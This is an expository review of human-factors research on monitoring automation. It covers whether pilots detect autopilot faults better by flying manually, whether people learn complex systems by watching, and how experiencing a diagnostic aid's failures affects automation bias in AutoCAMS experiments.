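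In one problem, the left engine lost all power over 60 seconds, and the autopilot held the heading by gradually turning the control column to the right. In the other, ice made the elevator, the surface that raises and lowers the nose, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. The autopilot countered by pushing the column forward, until it reached its limit after 92 seconds and the aircraft stalled. No gauge or warning showed the ice.

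| | Engine failure | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection time on autopilot | 20.4 s (range 9–39) | 77.7 s (range 52–95) |
| Average detection time by hand | 20.8 s (range 8–42) | 69.8 s (range 37–92) |
| Statistical test of the difference | p = 0.888 | p = 0.058 |
| Most common first cue on autopilot | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20) | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Most common first cue by hand | Roll and yaw of the aircraft (13 of 20) | Repeated need to trim the nose down (20 of 20) |

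The pilots detected the engine failure equally fast whether they flew by hand or used the autopilot, but they noticed different signs. When flying by hand, most noticed the aircraft's tendency to roll and turn. On autopilot, most saw the pressure fall on the engine gauge, and the researchers suggest that not having to fly by hand gave them more time to scan it. The autopilot did not control the throttle, so pilots using it were not only watching. They still had to manage the airspeed, and five of them first noticed that it was falling.

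Some pilots who flew by hand must have countered the engine failure before they reported it. Without correction, the aircraft would have banked 45 degrees within 22 seconds, but the slowest pilot took 42 seconds to report a problem.

Manual flying probably helped pilots detect the ice, though the two roles differed more in late detections than in average time. Eight pilots on autopilot noticed nothing until the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues think those two had been pushing or trimming the nose down without realizing it, much as in McDonnell's anecdote.

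Some of the pilots flying by hand also tested the aircraft when they suspected that something was wrong. They stopped trimming and took all force off the column to see what the aircraft would do. If an autopilot is holding the column, the pilot has to switch it off before doing this.

#### Hands on a moving column

With the autopilot on, 13 of the 20 pilots kept their hands on the column during the icing flight. They noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average than the seven who didn't (p = 0.008). Two of the 13 failed to notice the ice before the stall, compared with six of the seven.

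That difference is larger than the one between flying by hand and using the autopilot. It suggests that a pilot who is only monitoring can get much of the benefit of control by feeling the autopilot's corrections. But the pilots chose whether to hold the column, and those who held it may also have been the more careful monitors. An experiment that assigned pilots to hold the column or not could settle this.

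Feeling the control column move mattered less when a gauge showed the problem. Thirteen pilots had their hands on the column during the engine failure on autopilot, but none said its movement was what first alerted them. By the average detection time of 20 seconds, the engine gauge had already dropped, while the column would have turned only about 10 degrees if it moved at a steady rate.

Touching the controls helps pilots detect a fault only if the controls move with the autopilot's commands. Most aircraft have these *back-driven* controls, but some newer designs with electronic controls do not. In such a cockpit, the 12 pilots who found the ice from the movement of the column would have needed another cue, and the simulated aircraft had no display that showed the ice.

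A sign in the controls was also not enough for the pilots to identify the fault. They all correctly diagnosed the engine failure, but only six suggested ice as a cause of the other problem. Others suspected a jammed elevator, runaway trim, or shifted cargo or passengers. They could tell from the controls that the nose was tending to rise, but several different faults could cause that.

### Can one rule explain the results?

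In 1981 the engineer William Rouse offered a way to reconcile the Illinois experiments with the landing studies. He conjectured that being in control helps a person detect a fault if it provides cues to the fault and the workload is low enough for the person to use them. Otherwise, he wrote, control only adds work and takes attention away from looking for faults. Gawron, who quotes the passage, finds this highly plausible. Sheridan had similarly advised in 1976 letting the machine fly when steering takes so much attention that a person neglects other displays with important signs of failure.

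Rouse's conjecture fits both experiments. Steering a cursor was fairly simple and gave people a direct sign of the changed response. Landing an aircraft in gusts was demanding, and the controls gave little sign of the sideways drift. But this fit is weak evidence for the conjecture, because Rouse designed it to explain these results, and he did not specify how much workload is too much. Ephrath and Curry's analysis also suggests that his two conditions are not equally important, since the pilot's role affected detection more than workload did.

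The Delft experiment is a fairer test because it came more than 40 years later. Pilots could detect the ice only through the controls and the movement of the aircraft, and they did somewhat better when flying by hand. Flying by hand also gave them clear cues to the engine failure, and they evidently had enough attention to use them, but they detected it no sooner because the watchers had an equally good cue on the engine gauge. So being in control helps only if it gives the operator a better cue than a watcher can get from the display, and even with the ice, the evidence that it helped is borderline.

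Parasuraman, Molloy and colleagues reported a result in 1996 that fits the conjecture less well. As Gawron describes it, people did a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand while either monitoring an automated engine-status task or doing it by hand too. Those who did the engine-status task by hand detected 70% of the engine malfunctions, while those who monitored the automated version detected less than 40%. Pilots who monitored the automated version did better, but still detected less than 60%.

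Checking engine status does not involve steering, so doing it by hand would not have given people the kind of bodily cue that the cursor task did. It also gave them a third job. People who did it by hand still detected nearly twice as many malfunctions, although under Rouse's rule we would expect the manual work to be a burden. Gawron reports no false-alarm rates, so some of that difference could be because they were more willing to report faults.

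A more likely reason is that people look less often at something a machine is already checking. In another experiment by the same group, people detected fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable, as one would expect if they checked less because they trusted it. This is called complacency, and being in control helps prevent it, a benefit that Rouse's conjecture leaves out. People have to keep looking at a task they are doing themselves, but when they supervise a machine they can go a long time without looking before anything goes wrong.

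## Can people learn how a complex system works just by watching it?

People can learn a good deal about how a system works by watching it, provided they see its inputs as well as its outputs and keep testing their own guesses. Experiments with a simulated water tank support this, and most recent studies of medical simulation have found no clear difference between trainees who take part and those who watch. These results are more favorable to observation than those of the cursor experiment, in which people watched for days but learned little they could use later. Acting on the system still has advantages, especially for isolating one cause among several. Hardly any of this research measured whether people could notice a fault.

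### Working out an unfamiliar system

In the usual experiment, a person faces a computer simulation with a few inputs and outputs and doesn't know which inputs affect which outputs. During a learning phase, the person either sets the inputs or watches what happens under settings they didn't choose. The person then takes a structure test, which involves identifying which inputs affect which outputs, and a control test, which involves choosing inputs to bring the outputs to given targets.

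Suppose a water tank has two inputs, salt and carbon, and two outputs, chlorine and temperature. The hidden rules are:

chlorine = 500 + salt + carbon

temperature = 1,000 + carbon

| Trial | Salt | Carbon | Chlorine | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 540 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 40 | 540 | 1,040 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 580 | 1,040 |

The first two trials show which input affects which output, because only one input changes at a time. The third trial would show much less on its own, since either input could have raised the temperature.

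Now suppose the targets are 520 for chlorine and 1,050 for temperature. Reaching that temperature requires 50 units of carbon, which also raises chlorine by 50, so salt has to be set to −30. A person who missed the link between carbon and chlorine would set salt to 20 and get a chlorine level of 570.

Someone who only watched these trials could work all of this out just as well as the person who chose the settings. But if trial 3 were the only one available, the watcher would have to rely on it, while the person at the controls could try something more informative.

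### Watching with a question in mind

In *Factors Mediating the Success of Observation-based Problem Solving*, Osman (2007) had 64 students learn about a tank with three inputs and three outputs only by watching it. They saw 12 trials, presented as checks someone had run at a water purification plant. On each trial they clicked once to see the inputs and again to see the outputs, and they could study the numbers for as long as they liked. The students were in four groups of 16 that differed only in their instructions. Afterwards, they all had to control the tank themselves.

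| Instructions while watching | Knowledge of the structure | Later control |
|---|---|---|
| Pay close attention to the inputs and outputs | Better | Better |
| Judge how well the worker reaches and keeps set targets | Worse | Worse |
| Pay close attention, but make no predictions | Worse | Worse |
| Judge the worker, but also make predictions and learn from the results | Better | Better |

The better groups scored 0.27 to 0.29 higher on the structure tests, where the maximum was 1. In the control tests, the other two groups missed their targets by roughly 40 to 60% more. (Both comparisons assume that the figures Osman prints as t statistics are really differences between group averages, since t statistics that small could not be significant.)

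The students in the second group, whose job was much like that of a supervisor checking that a plant meets its targets, learned less about why the outputs moved. The fourth group had the same job but also had to make predictions, and did about as well as the students who had no targets. So the target did no lasting harm as long as people kept testing their ideas.

Burns and Vollmeyer, who developed this version of the tank task, attribute the effect of a target to what people search for. People with a target look for settings that produce it, while people without one are freer to ask which input caused which change and to check the answer on the next trial.

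Osman also thought that testing ideas helps people apply what they know. Among the students who were free to test their ideas, those who knew the structure better made smaller control errors (r = −0.54). The link was weaker and not statistically significant among the rest (r = −0.28). But each correlation is based on only 32 students, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

None of the 64 students learned by acting, so this experiment shows how to watch well but not whether watching is as good as acting. Osman compared the two directly in *Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* (2008). According to Osman's summary, differences in how well people later controlled the system came from the goal they had while learning, not from whether they had acted or watched. Having a specific target made both groups worse at controlling it.

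In a second comparison (Osman, 2008, *Seeing is as Good as Doing*), 96 people learned to control a complex system by acting or by watching. Some also had to describe each change as a conditional statement, such as "if carbon goes up, the temperature goes up". Stating these rules improved control, knowledge of the system and insight into one's own performance, both for those who acted and for those who watched.

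These results make it hard to argue that people must act to learn, but they are weaker evidence that watching works as well as acting. If Osman split the 96 people evenly between acting and watching, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a difference half that size.

Better self-insight matters because watching can make people overconfident. Kardas and O'Brien (2018) found that people who repeatedly watch others perform a skill before trying it may overestimate how well they could do it. A trainee supervisor who has watched many smooth shifts could make the same mistake. Having the trainee state a rule and then check it would expose at least some of what he or she doesn't know.

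Observers can also learn what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a gauge always falls before a pump stops. An observer might conclude that the gauge drives the pump, or that falling pressure affects both. If pressure is the cause, a falling gauge is a reason to expect the pump to stop, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. In four experiments reported in *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer had people learn about causes purely by observation. The learners then made different predictions depending on whether they believed an event had happened on its own or someone had brought it about.

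### The case for acting

Dianne Berry's *The Role of Action in Implicit Learning* (1991) is an early source for the opposite view. According to Osman, Berry and Lee (1995) both found that people who had watched a system being run were worse at controlling it than people who had practised. Researchers took this as a sign that people store declarative knowledge (knowing that carbon raises the temperature) separately from procedural knowledge (knowing how to get the temperature where you want it). On this account, watching produces mainly declarative knowledge, and practice produces mainly procedural knowledge.

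Osman objected that Berry had handicapped the observers. Under Berry's instructions, they should "not be induced to use a more deliberate hypothesis testing mode". Lee's observers had to learn a rule passively. Osman based her third group's instructions on Berry's, and those students did poorly.

This is a good objection, because the 2007 experiment shows that telling observers not to make predictions harms their learning. But we still don't know whether Berry's observers would have caught up with the people who practised if Berry had let them predict.

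#### When both people see the same events

A simple comparison of acting and watching is also hard to interpret because a person who acts chooses what to try, and so may see more informative events than a person who watches. If the person who acts learns more, the reason could be better evidence or some benefit of having chosen it.

A *yoked* design separates these explanations. Each observer is paired with one person who acted, and sees exactly what that person's actions produced. If the person who acted still does better, the reason can't be better evidence on the screen. Comparing the observers with a third group, who watch the system run on its own, shows whether the actions produced evidence that was useful to someone only watching.

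Funke (1993), in *Microworlds Based on Linear Equation Systems*, describes a yoked experiment with 32 students in Bonn. The system was an invented planet on which the numbers of some creatures affected the numbers of others. One species, the Sisen, followed this rule:

Sisen next week = 0.9 × Sisen this week + 2 × Mukern + 0.5 × Raskeln

For 28 simulated weeks, the students in control explored the planet by deciding how many Mukern and Raskeln to add or remove, while their "experimental twins" saw the same data. With 300 Sisen, 12 Mukern and −1 Raskeln, for example, the next week would bring 270 + 24 − 0.5, or about 293 Sisen. Then every student had to bring the number of each creature to a given target.

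The students who had acted were better at reaching the targets, but the observers seemed to know more about which creatures affected which. Half the students in each role also had to predict the next week's numbers. They learned more than the rest, averaging 1.02 against 0.57 on Funke's index of knowledge. This result agrees with Osman's later findings on prediction.

The results are tentative because each combination of role and prediction had only eight students, and Funke accepted differences at the 10% level of significance instead of the usual 5%. The final test also favoured the students who had acted, because they had already set the inputs 28 times and the observers never had. The observers' knowledge might be more useful to someone who will supervise the planet rather than run it.

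Research on movement hints at a similar split. In *Watch and Learn*, Larssen, Ong and Hodges (2012) compared people who practised two aiming tasks in succession with people who watched them. The observers learned the second task and remembered the first better than those who had practised both. Their reaction times and their awareness of what had changed suggested that they had learned a conscious strategy. Physical practice instead updated an automatic internal model, so learning the second task interfered with the first.

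If observers learn mainly strategies they can put into words, that would help explain why Funke's observers described the system well but ran it less well. It would also fit Kessel and Wickens's conclusion that people build separate internal models when they watch and when they steer.

#### Shaking a puck to find its weight

The strongest evidence for acting over watching comes from a task that did not require people to control anything. Bramley, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum (2016), in *Natural science*, showed people coloured pucks sliding around a screen and asked whether two labelled pucks attracted each other, repelled each other or did neither, and whether one was heavier. Some people could grab the pucks with the mouse and throw them. Others watched the pucks move undisturbed, and a yoked group watched recordings of what the first group had done.

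| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbed the pucks | 20 | 66% |
| Watched undisturbed pucks | 24 | 53% |
| Watched someone else's actions | 20 | 54% |

Guessing would have produced a score of about 33%. The 20 yoked observers each saw the same events on screen as the person they were watching, but only four did better than that person. Observers tended to do somewhat better when that person had experimented well (r = 0.49), but as a group they learned no more than people who watched undisturbed pucks.

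The people who grabbed the pucks were testing them. Some shook each puck from side to side, because a heavy one follows the mouse more slowly. Others put the unlabelled pucks in a corner, then pushed one labelled puck towards the other to see how it reacted.

Bramley and colleagues suggest several reasons why people learn less from watching an experiment than from performing it. The person performing it knows what each action is meant to test, while a spectator who is wondering about weight may learn little from a test of whether objects attract each other. The person acting also looks at the right place before anything happens there, and feels how fast the mouse is moving, which matters when judging weight.

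This last advantage would not exist in a task where people type in numbers, such as the water tank. Osman's observers also saw only one set of numbers at a time and could study it at leisure. In the puck task, four objects moved at once, and a spectator could easily miss the moment that mattered. That may be why watching helped people much more in Osman's experiment than in the puck task.

### What people miss while they are acting

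In a pilot study with 60 people, Bramley and colleagues found no overall advantage to acting. People who watched answered 64% of the questions correctly, compared with 61% for those who could grab the pucks and 62% for those who could only hit them with a simulated fist.

The two groups also learned different things, which the averages don't show. People who grabbed the pucks were better at recognizing repulsion, with 77% correct against 68% for those who watched. A repelling pair rarely comes close together on its own, so being able to push the pucks together helps. Some of the simulated worlds also had a force pulling everything in one direction, like gravity. In worlds without it, 57% of the watchers noticed its absence, but only 30% of those who grabbed the pucks did. Bramley and colleagues think that people who were busy with single pucks neglected how the whole system behaved.

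Other differences helped the watchers. The simulation restarted whenever the pucks came to rest, so people who watched saw about twice as much movement as people who grabbed the pucks. The researchers corrected this for the main experiment. They also dropped the question about the general force, which watchers had found easy to identify, and asked about weight instead, which is hard to judge without handling the pucks. The advantage of acting in the main experiment therefore depends partly on which questions the researchers asked.

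Funke noticed a related problem. The Sisen in his simulation decline by a tenth every week even if nobody does anything. The easiest way to discover this is to leave the system alone. But people seldom do, Funke writes, because they wrongly believe they learn only by intervening. Once they start adding Mukern, the natural decline gets mixed up with the effects of their own actions.

This gives operators a practical reason to spend some time just watching. A slow loss of pressure in a boiler is hard to spot if someone keeps adjusting the burner. Someone who has watched the boiler settle on its own has a better idea of what it does when nobody interferes.

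### Trainees who watch simulated emergencies

When medical schools train students with simulations, a few students treat a mannequin or an actor playing a patient, while the others often watch from the same room or by video. Schools with many students and few simulators also want to know how much students miss by only watching.

Amechghal, Naciri and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of the learner role in healthcare simulation-based education*, reviewed 15 studies of 1,799 trainees, 87% of them nursing students. They did not calculate an average effect because the studies' methods differed too much, so the review gives no overall estimate of how far observers fall behind hands-on learners, if they do at all.

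Eight of the studies measured knowledge straight after the simulation. Trainees in both roles improved in all eight, and in seven there was no statistically significant difference between the roles. In the eighth, Blanié and colleagues compared trainees who only observed with trainees who took part in one scenario and observed the rest. The mixed group knew more than the observers straight afterwards, but not three months later.

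The few other differences mostly favoured active participants. In one study, they had better technical skills 14 days after training (p = 0.047). In another, trainees who kept the active role through repeated scenarios performed better than others. Active participants also had stronger positive and negative emotions during the simulation. In a study of care for dying patients, they improved more in coping with death.

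A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the roles are equal. Three of the studies were very small, and only 10 of the 15 assigned the roles at random. No study followed the trainees into real clinical work.

In all 15 studies, observers and active participants joined a *debriefing*, a discussion of the scenario afterwards. This may partly explain why the observers did well, since a good debriefing makes people explain what happened and why, much as Osman's instructions made people state rules. In seven of the studies, observers also had a checklist or other guidance on what to look for. The evidence is therefore stronger for structured watching followed by discussion than for watching alone.

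### Learning alone or with an adviser

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) tested how well people learn with an automated adviser, using a simulated nuclear power plant. The 55 participants had 30 minutes to discover what the plant was for and what rules it followed by moving control rods, adding water and watching the results. Twenty-two could ask a talking computer what it would do next and why, another 22 could ask a humanoid robot, and the remaining 11 had no help. The computer and the robot each had two styles of explanation, which made four advised groups.

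The self-taught participants did better on a later knowledge test than three of the four advised groups, mainly on questions that described the state of the plant and asked for the reasons behind a given action. The researchers had expected the advised groups to learn more.

This experiment compared people who worked things out alone with people who could ask for the answer. Everyone in it operated the plant, so its results are not evidence against learning by observation. The self-taught group also got more practice, because they made decisions faster and took more actions in the same half hour. They produced more energy and damaged the plant more often. Their extra knowledge could have come from any of these differences, including the accidents. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the group had only 11 people.

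Still, the result fits Osman's. People who ask an expert what to do next get a good action without having to make a prediction, much like people who watch with instructions not to predict. In both cases, people learned less about how the system worked.

### From knowing a system to noticing its faults

The laboratory experiments measured how well people understood or controlled a system that was working normally, and none asked people to report a fault. Knowing how the parts of a system affect each other should help people detect faults, and should help even more with diagnosing them. Suppose an operator adds carbon to the two-input tank, and chlorine rises as usual but the temperature doesn't change. An operator who knows that carbon normally raises both can tell that something is wrong, and can rule out an empty carbon supply because then neither output would have changed. A person could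 learn these effects by watching.

Real faults are rarely so clear. The tank always gave the same response to the same inputs, so an operator would never have to learn how much variation is normal. Neither Osman nor Funke measured whether watching teaches this, and their scores don't measure false alarms. Unlike most supervisors, Osman's students had unlimited time and knew that a test was coming.

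These results are also hard to compare directly with the cursor experiment, in which only manual practice made people better at monitoring. Observers of the tank saw every input, but people who watched the autopilot could not see its commands. Observation may have failed in the cursor experiment because learners need to see the commands as well as the system's response. An experimenter could test this by training two groups to watch the autopilot, one with its commands displayed and one without, and then having both look for faults on the same screen.

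## Does living through a machine's failures teach more than being warned about them?

People who have used an automatic aid while it failed check it more carefully afterwards than people who were only warned that it could fail. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology found this in a series of experiments with engineering students. But the extra care mostly applied to the kind of failure the students had experienced. Students who had experienced missed alarms watched more closely for faults the aid didn't report, but accepted its wrong diagnoses as readily as anyone else.

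The experiments isolate the effect of experiencing failures fairly well. Every student first practised finding and repairing faults by hand, so the groups did not differ in manual control, and all of them worked with the aid in the later test. The groups differed in whether the aid had already failed while they were using it. The main limitation is that the researchers mostly measured how much people checked, not how well they could tell faulty readings from normal ones.

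### A life-support system with an automatic aid

The students supervised AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five automatic subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or jams, or a sensor fails. The student then has to identify the fault and order the right repair, which takes 60 seconds. A wrong repair order leaves the fault in place.

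When something goes wrong, an automatic aid raises an alarm and displays a diagnosis, usually with the steps for dealing with the fault. In the most automated version, it also carries out those steps once the student confirms them. The aid can miss a fault, in which case a student who relies on the alarm makes an omission error. It can also display the wrong diagnosis, and a student who accepts it makes a commission error.

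The student can check the aid against the raw readings, which include tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it, then appears for 10 seconds. The student also has two side tasks that compete for attention, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random. Few real control rooms hide their gauges like this, but hiding them let the researchers log which readings each student opened and when.

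### How the researchers scored checking

For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out in advance which readings a person would need to confirm it. They then scored the student's check:

verification score = needed readings opened / all needed readings

In the later experiments, a simple fault took two readings to confirm and a harder one took three or four. If a diagnosis needs four readings and the student opens three of them, plus two irrelevant ones, the score is 0.75. A student who accepts the diagnosis without opening any readings scores 0. For the hardest faults, the readings fitted two diagnoses equally well, so the student also had to probe the system, which means intervening in it to see which diagnosis was right. Each intervention counted as one of the needed steps.

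The score doesn't work for missed alarms, because the aid displays no diagnosis to verify. For those, the researchers counted how many readings the student opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid indicated that all was well.

A score below 1 isn't necessarily a sign of complacency, because it compares people with someone who checks everything every time. Whether that much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the aid is wrong (*p*), how much a wrong repair costs (*L*) and how much the check costs (*c*). Checking pays when

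p × L > c

If the aid is wrong once in 20 diagnoses, a full check is worthwhile only when a wrong repair is more than 20 times as bad as having to do the check. A wrong repair is probably that bad on a spacecraft, but not with every aid. The researchers had told the students to check, though, so a low score at least shows that a student was not following instructions.

### Training with wrong diagnoses

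The Berlin group first studied wrong diagnoses, in a 2006 conference paper and a 2008 article by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Some participants experienced wrong diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, summarizes the 2006 results. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told, but they looked at the system no more often when the aid displayed no alarm.

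The 2008 article had 24 participants. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of them accepted a wrong diagnosis in the test, and that people who did so had generally checked the aid less. The 21% is only five people, too few to show whether this kind of training prevents the error itself, though there is better evidence that it increases checking.

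### Training with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure. They told 24 students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. In the training that followed, half the students worked with an aid that missed two of ten faults but diagnosed the other eight correctly. For the rest, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten. The researchers later excluded one student who had not followed the procedure.

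The students then supervised the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and displayed a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid showed no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
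| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The difference at the first missed alarm is large. The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 students against 2 of 11, which would be unlikely if the training had made no difference (p < 0.01). The difference in how often students opened readings is less certain because it barely reached statistical significance.

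The students who had only been warned had nearly caught up by the second missed alarm in the test. One missed alarm during the test apparently taught them about as much as two in training had taught the others. So the main benefit of experiencing a failure in training may be that the first surprise comes when nothing is at stake.

The students who experienced missed alarms also got help noticing them. They wrote down every fault they found, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. Without this feedback, the failures might have taught them less, because people who overlook a fault may never learn that there was one. The experiment therefore supports training that combines failures with feedback.

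The study also can't show that warnings are useless, because both groups were warned. It shows only that experience added something to the warning, and that with the warning alone, 8 of 10 students were unprepared for the first missed alarm.

#### The wrong diagnosis at the end

The last row of the table is a poor test of the training because the wrong diagnosis came at the end. By then the aid had missed two faults in front of every student, including the students for whom it had never failed in training. It is fairer to compare how thoroughly the two groups checked the first nine diagnoses, before the aid had failed in the test. The groups did not differ there either, although with 23 students the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

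The late timing does make the result more striking in one way, because all the participants had just worked with an aid that missed two faults, and about three quarters still accepted its wrong diagnosis.

Over the first nine faults, the students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. But how much a student checked for missed alarms did not predict whether the student would accept a wrong diagnosis.

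### Why the lesson is so narrow

In research on simpler warning systems, Meyer (2004) distinguished *compliance*, which is acting when a warning comes on, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions when the system indicates that all is well. When a system fails to warn of a fault, operators have reason to rely less on its silence, but no obvious reason to doubt the warnings it does give. Researchers still disagree about how independent compliance and reliance are, and Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust of one function spread to others.

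The students were right, to some extent, to treat the two functions separately. If an aid often misses faults but correctly diagnoses every fault it detects, it makes sense to watch for unannounced faults and accept the diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues consider the ability to tell functions apart desirable for this reason.

Training can cover only some of the ways a machine can fail. The missed-alarm training may have taught students that the aid's silence was unreliable, but it also showed them eight diagnoses that were all correct, which proved misleading in the test. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function the operator depends on. That is feasible for an aid with two functions but becomes harder as the number of functions grows.

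#### One week later

The students in the Berlin missed-alarm experiment went straight from training to the test, but an experiment published in 2016 left a week in between. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with an automatic repair facility. Some had a facility that always worked, some had one that detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and some had one that missed faults altogether. A week later, all of them worked for three hours with a facility that failed in both ways.

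People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, as the Berlin results would suggest. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. The training produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test session.

Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is more dangerous than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people a decision aid that worked correctly many times before it failed. Wrong advice then reduced people's accuracy much more than missing advice did. If a training programme has time for only one kind of failure, these results support using wrong advice.

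### How long does one failure make people careful?

The Berlin group also tested how the effect of a failure changes as the aid continues to work. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported this experiment, and Manzey and colleagues included it in their 2012 article, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

The researchers expected each correct diagnosis to raise trust and make checking feel less necessary. Skipping a check usually has no bad consequences, so it could become a habit. They expected a failure to have a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

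To test this, they divided 88 students into four groups of 22. Only two of the groups saw a wrong diagnosis at the very start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a final wrong diagnosis. All the students had heard that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check it.

The students' trust changed much as expected. In the long session without an early failure, their ratings rose over the first three half-hour blocks and fell sharply after the final wrong diagnosis. In the long session with an early failure, trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Reichenbach and colleagues estimated it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. A second failure reduced trust again, but by less than the first.

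When checking the aid, the students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others. This difference lasted for the whole two hours, even as trust recovered. So a person can regain trust in an aid and still keep the habit of checking it.

However, the group without an early failure showed no clear decline in checking over the same two hours, even though correct diagnoses raised those students' trust. Perhaps carelessness takes weeks or longer to develop. Manzey and colleagues note that in real work such effects build up over months and years.

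#### Who accepted the final wrong diagnosis

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Across all four groups, students who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis were much less likely to accept another. Reichenbach and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant (p < 0.03), though an exact test on the same numbers gives a p-value just under 0.05.

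But almost all of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the totals were three students against two. The protection could wear off within two hours, even while people continue to open the readings, or the result could be chance, because the numbers are tiny. The students without an earlier failure made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, whereas growing carelessness would have produced more. The experiment gives fair evidence that one failure protects people from a similar one soon afterwards, but very little evidence about what happens later.

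### Looking at the evidence without using it

A person who checks everything can still miss a fault. In the first experiment of a 2012 article, Manzey and colleagues gave 42 students one of three versions of a diagnostic aid, while another 14 worked without one. None of the 42 had seen the aid fail before it gave a wrong diagnosis late in the session.

Eighteen of the students with an aid accepted its wrong diagnosis, although 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The evidence was clear enough for 13 of the 14 students without an aid to identify the same fault correctly. This compares how students performed at the moment of the fault, not what they had learned, but it suggests that the displayed diagnosis itself hindered them.

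The log of mouse clicks shows that, while the aid was right, the students who would later catch its error spent about as long on each reading as those who would miss it. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, only the students who caught the error slowed down. They had evidently noticed that something didn't fit, while the others seem to have looked at the readings without really checking them.

In the later experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it:

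- six had not opened all the needed readings;
- four had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed;
- one had opened them all and reported them correctly, but accepted the diagnosis anyway without giving a clear reason.

Three of those four students said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid's diagnosis had been right. The flow was actually much lower. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

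Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and attribute it to a withdrawal of attention, which is plausible, especially given the timing data from the first experiment. But the students answered after they had accepted the diagnosis, so some may have seen the low flow, not understood it, and then remembered a value that fitted their decision. The researchers consider such explanations unlikely because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid, but they can't fully rule them out by questioning students afterwards.

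Professionals make similar errors. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, in which pilots looked at the autopilot's mode indicator and still got the mode wrong. In an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder, pilots followed an aid's wrong advice about icing even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

A student who opened all four needed readings and took in none of them would still get a perfect verification score of 1.0. So when failure training raises the score from 92% to 97%, people are opening more readings, but they may not be thinking harder about them. The lower error rate in the short sessions suggests that the extra checking did involve some thought.

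People also tended to skip checks that required more than looking at readings. For the hardest faults in the first 2012 experiment, students with the most automated aid usually opened the needed readings but often skipped the interventions needed to tell which diagnosis was right. They were the only group whose aid carried out the repair steps for them. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students' habit of leaving actions to the aid had carried over to how they checked it. If so, an aid that acts for people may especially discourage checks that require action.

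### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias, the tendency behind both omission and commission errors, "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-authored all the Berlin experiments described here. Two years after the review, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

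The two statements are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". After training with missed alarms, 2 of 11 students still overlooked the first fault the aid missed, and 2 of 44 students accepted a wrong diagnosis even after encountering one earlier in the session. No version of the training eliminated errors in every condition. But both groups did far better than students who had only been warned, so it would be wrong to conclude from the review that training makes no difference.

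The Berlin results more strongly support the part of the claim about instructions. Students who had been told that the aid could fail and that they should check it still accepted wrong diagnoses, at rates from 20% to about 75% depending on the experiment. This wide range among similar students shows how much these errors depend on the details of the task, so a trainer can't assume that the 4.5% error rate in one experiment would hold for another aid.

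It's also unclear whether experiencing failures makes people better judges of the aid or just more suspicious of it. A suspicious person would catch more wrong diagnoses but also reject more correct ones. Students in the first experiment of 2012 ordered the correct repair for almost every fault the aid had diagnosed correctly, so they rarely rejected good advice, but none of them had experienced a failure beforehand. For participants who had, the researchers report only how much they checked and whether they accepted the final wrong diagnosis, which isn't enough to calculate how well they could tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

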